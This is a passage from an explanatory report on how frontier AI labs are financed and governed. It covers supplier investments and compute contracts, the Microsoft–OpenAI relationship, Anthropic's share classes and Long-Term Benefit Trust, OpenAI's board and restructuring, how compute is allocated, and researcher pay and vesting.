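The suppliers had already promised much of this money. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that Google's purchase reduced the financing still available from Google to $10 billion, and that AMD's counted towards a commitment to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Nvidia had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. If Cape Fear Advisors are right to link that agreement to the November purchase, only $3.5 billion of the $26 billion was new. Anthropic still benefited from getting the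 cash at once instead of having to meet conditions for it later.

Amazon has the largest financial interest in Anthropic of any supplier, mainly because of $6.2 billion in old interest-free loans that convert into shares at about $3.37 each. At the listing price those shares were worth about $152.8 billion. Only some of the loans converted in November, because Amazon had agreed to an ownership cap of 12% and chose not to waive it. After the listing Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. This is above 12% presumably because the cap is measured against a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Google held 13.4% of the outstanding shares and has a cap of 14.99%.

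If any of the loans are unpaid when they mature, Amazon can ask for cash or deduct the money from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. The amount Amazon owes can be large, because the marketplaces where cloud companies resell Anthropic's models brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A company that rents computing power to Anthropic may therefore also be holding some of the payments from Anthropic's customers.

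When a supplier invests in a lab and the lab uses the money to rent the supplier's machines, critics call the arrangement circular financing. The supplier reports the rent as revenue, which can make demand look stronger than it is. If the lab failed, the supplier would lose an investment and a large customer at the same time.

Google and Amazon's investments in Anthropic can fund only part of what it must spend on their clouds. Google can invest up to $30 billion under the 2026 agreement, a quarter of Anthropic's spending commitment to it, and Amazon can invest up to $20 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's commitment to it. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and a compute bill of $9.9 billion, which left about $7 billion for its other costs.

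An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of that rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic can't draw any of this loan in cash, so it can use the loan only to pay Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $10 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years. Broadcom gains a customer that can keep the machines when it is short of cash, but Broadcom also bears more of the loss if Anthropic never recovers.

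The Broadcom lease is part of Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for leasing its own sites. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes one in Kentucky, where the data centre company TeraWulf recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 MW, to be ready in stages during 2027 and 2028. Chip leases are much shorter, so Anthropic could later fill the building with a different supplier's chips. But it would owe rent on the building through several generations of chips, regardless of demand.

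### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft shows how a supplier's power over a lab can change over time. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. It invested more in 2021, and reportedly a further $10 billion from 2023. Microsoft also received a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products and a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%. OpenAI gained computing power that it could not otherwise have afforded, but it gave up the right to use other cloud providers and supplied its best models to a company that could use them to compete with it. Microsoft listed OpenAI among its competitors in its 2024 annual report.

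Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow, and the board took him back. The staff's threat to leave mattered at least as much as Microsoft's offer, but the offer made the threat believable because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to continue the work.

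The exclusivity ended in stages:

- **January 2025.** When OpenAI announced its Stargate programme with Oracle and SoftBank, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to another supplier only if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity itself.
- **October 2025.** As part of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal. In return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. Microsoft got a stake of about 27% and a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. Until then, other companies that wanted to build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface still had to use Azure.
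- **27 April 2026.** Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud, and that its own licence would no longer be exclusive. It also accepted a cap on the total revenue share that OpenAI pays it. OpenAI lost the share of revenue that Microsoft had been paying in the other direction. It also agreed to go on paying Microsoft until 2030 whatever its technical progress, whereas under the October terms the payments would have stopped once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft remained its main cloud partner, and new products still come to Azure first unless Microsoft can't or won't support them.

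Over these fifteen months OpenAI recovered nearly all the freedom to choose suppliers that it had given up in 2019, in exchange for shares, a long licence and an enormous purchase commitment. Microsoft's hold changed from a veto over OpenAI's choice of suppliers to a claim on OpenAI's earnings. That may suit Microsoft well, since it no longer has to build all the computing capacity OpenAI wants and still profits if OpenAI succeeds with other suppliers.

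### OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Amazon

OpenAI used its new freedom to make commitments to other suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists about $300 billion with Oracle and $730.4 billion in total. AIStockWire compiles these figures at face value and includes upper limits, so they reflect the size of the announcements better than what OpenAI will have to pay.

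The Oracle contract reportedly lasts about five years from 2027, at about $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's entire revenue in the financial year that ended in May 2025. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. OpenAI would struggle to find as much capacity elsewhere, and Oracle would struggle to find another customer of that size, so neither could easily punish the other.

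Amazon signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion more over eight years, partly on about 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon invested only $15 billion at the start, and the rest depended on conditions. Amazon also gained the right to sell OpenAI's new platform for managing AI agents to its own cloud customers. This was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights, which Microsoft gave up two months later.

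Amazon now owns shares in the two biggest independent labs and has contracts with them, which AIStockWire values at $248 billion. Suppliers usually take shares in labs, but in October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing. OpenAI can buy them in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. A lab can evidently ask for part of the gain when its order can raise a supplier's share price.

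Little is known about how easily OpenAI could leave these contracts. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable and none of OpenAI's, but this difference reflects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic had to describe its terms to sell shares, and OpenAI has had no such obligation. Even Anthropic blacked out many details, including chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's financing and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's.

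### Do suppliers control the labs?

Suppliers' power over the labs comes mostly from contracts and scarcity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first. A lab can sue over a missed delivery, but a court can't restore the months of research it lost. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. Anthropic can cancel the part of its Microsoft contract that covers undelivered capacity, which saves money but still leaves it short of machines.

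Suppliers also learn about their customers' plans, because a lab reserving capacity has to tell its cloud provider years in advance roughly how much computing power it will need, where, and on which chips. Google and SpaceX can compare this with their own labs' plans. Anthropic's prospectus also lists the risk that suppliers could use what they learn to compete with Anthropic.

The usual defence is to have several suppliers. Anthropic spent years building software to spread its work among them. This protects it if one supplier fails or withdraws, but gives it less bargaining power over price than one might expect, because moving work from Amazon to Google saves nothing on the Amazon bill once Anthropic's spending there falls to the minimum it agreed to spend. Minimums with several suppliers can leave a lab little freedom to choose between them. Its bargaining power is mainly over capacity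 it has not yet ordered, and Anthropic has had a great deal of capacity still to order because it has been growing so fast.

Some suppliers depend heavily on the lab in return. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, divided the average yearly value of each contract with Anthropic by the supplier's revenue. For Nscale, a young cloud company, a year of the contract was worth about 23 times its revenue. The figure was 63% for SpaceX, 39% for both Broadcom and Akamai, a company that runs internet infrastructure, 4.1% for Google, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. SpaceX's right to leave on 90 days' notice therefore looks less threatening, because using it would cost SpaceX a large part of its income.

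The percentages for the three big cloud companies understate how much Anthropic matters to them, since their revenue includes shopping, advertising and office software. The minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon makes up about 19% of the future business that customers have contracted with Amazon's cloud division. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice that minimum, so it would be foolish to damage Anthropic to get a better price on the contract. Amazon could still favour its own projects in smaller ways that did not hurt Anthropic's share price.

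Suppliers have almost no formal say in Anthropic's decisions. Nearly all their shares are non-voting. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, the shares generally gain voting rights only when the supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer. Financing contracts give suppliers some influence, because they can hold back money if the lab misses a target. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers can limit how fast a lab grows and take a large part of what it earns, but there is little evidence that they decide what it researches or when it releases a model.

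In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained shares, rights to revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to be an exclusive supplier. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, make it costly for a lab to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked.

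The report described possible harms and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It predates most of the contracts in this section. Exclusivity is now less of a concern, since OpenAI and Anthropic each have several suppliers. Changing supplier probably costs more now, because the contract minimums are much larger.

Regulators have since paid more attention to cloud computing as a whole than to the partnerships. The FTC has reportedly continued a broad investigation of Microsoft that includes its cloud and AI businesses. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that competition between cloud providers was not working well, partly because few customers switch. It recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft under newer powers. In November 2025, the European Commission began examining whether the two companies' cloud services should come under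 the EU's strictest rules for large digital platforms.

The CMA had already reviewed the partnerships under merger law. In late 2024 it decided it had no power to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. It accepted that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019, but found that this had never become control, partly because OpenAI was by then less reliant on Microsoft for compute. The test in merger law is whether one company has gained enough influence over another to count as taking it over. A supplier with non-voting shares, an ownership cap and a ten-year minimum can have considerable power over a lab's finances without meeting that test.

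## Who has the final say inside a lab?

Suppliers invest enormous sums in the labs but get few votes. Founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote every other shareholder of Meta, and Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together can do so at Alphabet. Anthropic's seven co-founders have a majority on most questions but share control of the board with a trust. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation chooses all the directors.

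### Anthropic's five classes of share

In an ordinary company, someone who owns a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, separates voting from ownership through five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
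| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects a majority of the board and has no other votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

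The Class F share follows a founder-control structure at the data company Palantir, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). It keeps 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this will not reduce their control. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, Rijo reported.

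Suppose a pension fund owns 10% of the Class A shares. The class has 49.9% of the vote, so the fund has 4.99%. Even if every other Class A holder joined it, they would lose to the founders by 49.9% to 50.1%. In practice they would lose by more, because the founders hold Class A shares too. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

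Buying 10% of Anthropic's Class A shares would also cost more than $90 billion at the listing price, if two-thirds of the company's shares are Class A. This estimate assumes about 17 billion shares in total, because Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public-benefit work.

The pension fund would gain influence if a majority of the founders could not agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes would then be divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The fund would have its own 4.99% and, in effect, a tenth of the founders' 50.1%, for a total of 10%.

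### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold its directors to the company's mission. The trustees get nothing from Anthropic's profits. According to the prospectus, the trust has a general right to elect and remove a majority of the board.

That majority is less secure than it sounds. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust alone fills three of the board's seven seats, and shareholders, in practice the founders, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, who would give it a majority, but it can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

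Stock exchanges normally require independent directors on a nominating committee. Nasdaq makes an exception for a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exception to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. Her seat gives the founders a way to limit the trust's power.

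Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty in October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as loops (2026) describes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

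*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can't order the company to delay a model, but they can advise and can replace the three directors they chose. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give them advance notice of certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that their directors could object in time. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported on 22 October that the trust could block some major decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed.

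The trust's directors are Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In October Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee. Both have run large organisations, but neither made his career in AI. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

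### Overruling the trust, and outlasting the founders

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' help. They need that help because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's directors. Employees vote through their Class E shares on what Popular AI calls specified protections, and an early press report described those votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Apparently, neither the founders nor the employees can overrule the trust alone.

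This arrangement seems to differ from the original. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics objected that investors might be able to abolish the trust as soon as it got in their way. Now the people best placed to override it work at the company. Employees may be more attached to the mission than outside investors, but they report to the founders, and many own shares that could lose value in a public fight.

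A co-founder leaves the Founder LLC by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and can also lose membership for misconduct or another "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share, so if only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote. Ya Libnan also reports that the founders' successors count towards the minimum, so the arrangement could last a long time.

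Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will decide general shareholder votes and elect the directors the trust does not elect. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust will then be the strongest single influence on the board. The board will split into three groups with three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Someone who bought control of the votes would have to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share, after which directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public-benefit purpose.

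### November 2023: OpenAI's board uses its power and loses

OpenAI's directors once had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have now. In November 2023 the non-profit's six-member board controlled the whole company, and investors had no vote. On 17 November four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

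The directors gave staff and investors almost no further explanation. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and the board reversed its decision (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted for the dismissal. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman agreed to return within five days of his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

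The directors gave way, although no court or regulator forced them to. If they had refused, they would have kept legal control of the company, but it would have had few staff, and Microsoft would have carried on the work. Their right to dismiss the chief executive was useful only if enough people would keep working under his replacement.

The case doesn't prove that a mission-minded board must always lose, because these directors had not prepared a lasting successor and never published the evidence that might have won over the staff. It is also unclear how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. Fortune describes it as reportedly due in part to them, but in March 2024 a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about product safety. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

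### OpenAI since October 2025

The October 2025 restructuring left the non-profit OpenAI Foundation in charge of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, and the right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Later share sales have diluted both stakes, but the Foundation keeps control whatever its percentage because it holds special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time.

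On paper this is more than Anthropic's trust can do. But the two boards began with almost the same members, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who sat only on the Foundation's board. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to a model or stop its release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds.

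The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, obtained conditions before letting OpenAI's restructuring go ahead. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. An ordinary public benefit corporation like Anthropic only has to balance the two. OpenAI Group has the same legal status as Anthropic and a stricter duty on safety, which Axios did not account for when it judged Anthropic's status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation.

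Anthropic's trustees are less exposed to financial pressure than the OpenAI Foundation, which funds its charitable work from its stake in OpenAI. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and any delay that lowered OpenAI's value would leave the Foundation with less to give away.

Elon Musk tried to have the courts undo the change. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, arguing that they had accepted his donations for a charity and then used it to build a business for private gain. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal. The structure remained in place, but the trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their founding promises. For now, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to hold the company to its mission.

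### Labs inside a parent company

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI have no shareholders of their own. Each lab's leaders answer to its parent company's chief executive, who answers to a board that the parent's controlling shareholders can replace.

- **Google.** Page and Brin own shares with ten votes each. In 2025 this gave them slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, though they owned only about an eighth of the company. Neither is chief executive. That job belongs to Sundar Pichai, so everyday authority over DeepMind and ultimate control of Alphabet are in different hands.
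- **Meta.** Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes in 2025 with about 13% of the shares. He is also chief executive and chairman. Meta created a new class of stock after he told directors he might leave California over a wealth tax, according to a headline that ran beside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026).
- **SpaceX.** Musk has a majority of the votes through shares that also carry ten votes each, and he runs the company. Its listing in June 2026 concentrated power in him, as Ya Libnan notes, whereas Anthropic's spreads it among seven people.

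No outside body has a right to choose directors at any of the three. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company, and later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure so that no single company would control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google ended those talks in 2021 without granting it. By then DeepMind depended on Google for money and computers, so it had little to bargain with except the threat that its researchers might leave.

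A controlling founder can protect a lab from investors who want quick profits, but can just as easily order the lab to pursue quick profits. Zuckerberg could build up Meta's lab at enormous expense in 2025 without asking other shareholders. His control also let Meta resist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety for years. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

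### Who divides the compute?

Company leaders decide which teams get chips, without a vote by shareholders or trustees. Brockman said in October 2025 that senior leaders at OpenAI, including Altman, split computing capacity between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects, and a small operations team moved chips between projects as needs changed. Anthropic's chief compute officer is Tom Brown, one of its seven co-founders. At Google and Meta, the parent company first decides how much computing capacity the lab gets.

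In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It publicly pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left, Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get compute, and OpenAI broke up the team. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

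The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured" by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. OpenAI ended 2023 with about 0.2 GW of capacity. A fifth of that is 0.04 GW, or about 2% of the 1.9 GW it had two years later. "Secured" may also have included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the figure. But OpenAI never explained publicly how it would count, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

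More information is available now, but little of it concerns safety. Epoch AI's estimates and Anthropic's prospectus separate research from serving customers, but not safety research from other research. Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video models "in order to direct our compute toward our research and safety priorities". The statement gives no amount, and "research" here includes making models more capable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to report how much compute they use to do so.

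A lab could easily inflate a single figure for the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Filters that check users' conversations use chips for as long as the model is in service. If a lab counted all of this, it could report a large share while its researchers on long-term risks waited for machines. Those researchers would learn more from a count of their requests for computing power and how many their managers approved. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but doing so doesn't give researchers chips for their experiments.

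### Can these structures withstand commercial pressure?

Defenders of Anthropic's structure argue that it removes a legal obstacle to doing the right thing. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because the price was so high. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest too, so Anthropic's board would have legal grounds to refuse a huge offer from a buyer it considered reckless.

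The founders' majority adds protection, since shareholders can't vote out directors for sacrificing profit. Defenders can point to Anthropic's past decisions, such as limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. At the listing, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

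Founder-controlled companies don't necessarily do badly for investors either. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, quoted by Lichtenberg, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't show that founder control itself helped, because the founders of the most promising companies can probably demand the most control.

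Sceptics reply that permission to put the public first does not oblige anyone to do it, and Delaware law supports them. A director of a public benefit corporation meets the duty to balance interests by making an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, which leaves room for very different choices. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so users, neighbours of a data centre and others whom the company harms cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

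Companies can also give up their status as public benefit corporations. xAI was founded as one in Nevada but had quietly dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own public purpose. Anthropic's trust makes it harder for the company to give up the status, but Gadinis doubts that the trust could force a change of direction, because the trustees would first have to remove directors and might not be able to remove a majority.

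Some of the strongest distrust comes from people who share Anthropic's fears about AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays the charge that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's practical decisions more than its formal safeguards do. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

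The opposite objection is that people whom nobody can remove may do harm in the name of a mission. Fortune compares OpenAI's old board to the board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that kept an independent board after the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. Unilever's managers could not easily replace that board. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no way to remove them if their idea of what benefits humanity is bad.

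Anthropic's past restraint is weak evidence either way. Its chips were scarce and earned a lot from coding and business customers, so giving up image and video models may have cost it little. Limiting Mythos Preview probably cost more, but Anthropic did that while it was still private and growing very fast. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit became costly, for example if Chinese models with fewer safeguards started taking customers.

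The November share sale has made it easier for Anthropic to afford a delay in releasing a model. Its reserves, including the proceeds, are about three and a half times the payments it has committed to make in the year to September 2027. Holding back a dangerous model for six months would therefore be unlikely to bankrupt the company. Directors considering such a delay would have more reason to worry about losing customers, many of whom can move to a rival with little or no notice.

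## How do labs recruit and keep scarce researchers?

A lab's board has little power if the people who train its models leave. OpenAI's directors learned this in 2023, when most employees threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Labs keep researchers mainly through vesting, in which employees gradually gain ownership of promised shares, usually over four years. Rivals respond with bigger offers, and some large companies have paid billions of dollars to hire a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up.

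### Why so few people have the experience

Researchers can learn some of what they need to know only from very large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Nobody can learn to handle this on the few dozen chips a university department might own.

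Researchers also learn which small-scale results to trust by watching large, expensive runs succeed or fail, since a design change may help a small model and do nothing for one a thousand times its size. A lab can afford few such runs, only some of its staff take part in the decisions, and it publishes little of what they learn. Even professors now join the labs to get access to compute, as 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

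Total headcount is a poor measure of how many scarce researchers a lab has, because most employees sell, support or build products. In 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,000 by late 2025 and reportedly planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. Meta's AI division had just under 3,000 after job cuts in October 2025.

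### What the labs pay

The famous offers of 2025 went to very few people. Research scientists at Meta earned between $305,000 and $581,000 a year, with a median of about $400,000, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025). Software engineers had base salaries of up to $480,000, and bonuses and shares could double or triple that.

Shares make up a larger part of pay at the independent labs. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's stock-based pay at $4.4 billion in 2024, more than its revenue that year. *The Wall Street Journal* later put the company's average stock-based pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. Both figures come from press reports.

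According to Anthropic's prospectus, staff held about 1.77 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares without any payment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) valued these at the listing price of $83, which comes to $43.9 million per employee. Staff must pay an average of $2.91 to use each option, which lowers the figure to about $42.9 million.

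Few employees have close to that amount. Early hires hold far more than recent ones, some awards belong to people who have left, and many awards have not vested. Cameron cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the number with more than $100 million at 400 or more. If Hill.com's estimates are roughly right, the typical employee has about $10 million, a quarter of the average.

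Other shareholders bear much of this cost, because their stake in the company shrinks with each new share issued to an employee. The staff awards equal about a fifth of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares after the listing, a total given in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

### How vesting holds people

Suppose a lab hires a researcher and promises her 80,000 shares when the price is $50, so the grant is worth $4 million. A quarter vests each year. After one year she owns 20,000 shares, and by leaving she would give up the other 60,000. What that costs her depends on the share price:

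| Share price when she leaves | Given up after one year | Given up after three years |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $50 | $3 million | $1 million |
| $150 | $9 million | $3 million |

If the lab's share price has tripled, leaving after a year costs her $9 million, more than twice the original offer. A rival has to promise at least that much to make up for her loss, and more to tempt her. Her own lab pays nothing extra for this, because the increase comes from its share price. If the price has halved, the rival has to make up only $1.5 million.

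The grant also does less to keep her as time passes. By the end of the third year she has one instalment left, and most labs would by then have given her another grant to keep her. Options can be even harder to match. Someone with options to buy shares at $2.91 gains about $80 on each when the share price is $83, whereas a new option at $83 has value only because the price may rise further.

Vesting can put recruits off, however, because those who fear being dismissed before their first shares vest may choose a safer job. In December 2025 OpenAI reportedly dropped its rule that staff had to stay six months before any shares vested.

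### Meta's recruiting campaign

Meta began its campaign after Llama 4, the model it released in April 2025, had a poor reception. Zuckerberg kept a list of the people he wanted and approached many of them himself. Most of the figures that made the campaign famous came from anonymous sources or from a competitor:

| Figure | Where it came from | How far Meta confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $300 million over four years | *Wired* | A Meta spokesman called such reports false |
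| $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Sam Altman, on a podcast | Meta's technology chief reportedly told staff that $100 million was some recruits' total pay, not a bonus |
| $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, head of Apple's AI models team | Bloomberg | Not confirmed |
| Up to $1.5 billion over six years for Andrew Tulloch, of Thinking Machines Lab | *The Wall Street Journal* | The same spokesman called the description inaccurate |
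| $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI | Press reports of the deal | The companies announced the investment, and Scale gave a valuation of over $29 billion, which fits the price |

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, complained that the packages had been "misrepresented all over the place". Andrew Bosworth, its technology chief, said that only a few leadership jobs commanded a premium. A package's headline value also assumes that the employee stays and meets any targets, and that the shares perform well. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta's grants usually depended on performance and could take more than four years to vest. Lutz, by contrast, wrote that shares often vested immediately, which would let a recruit leave with them.

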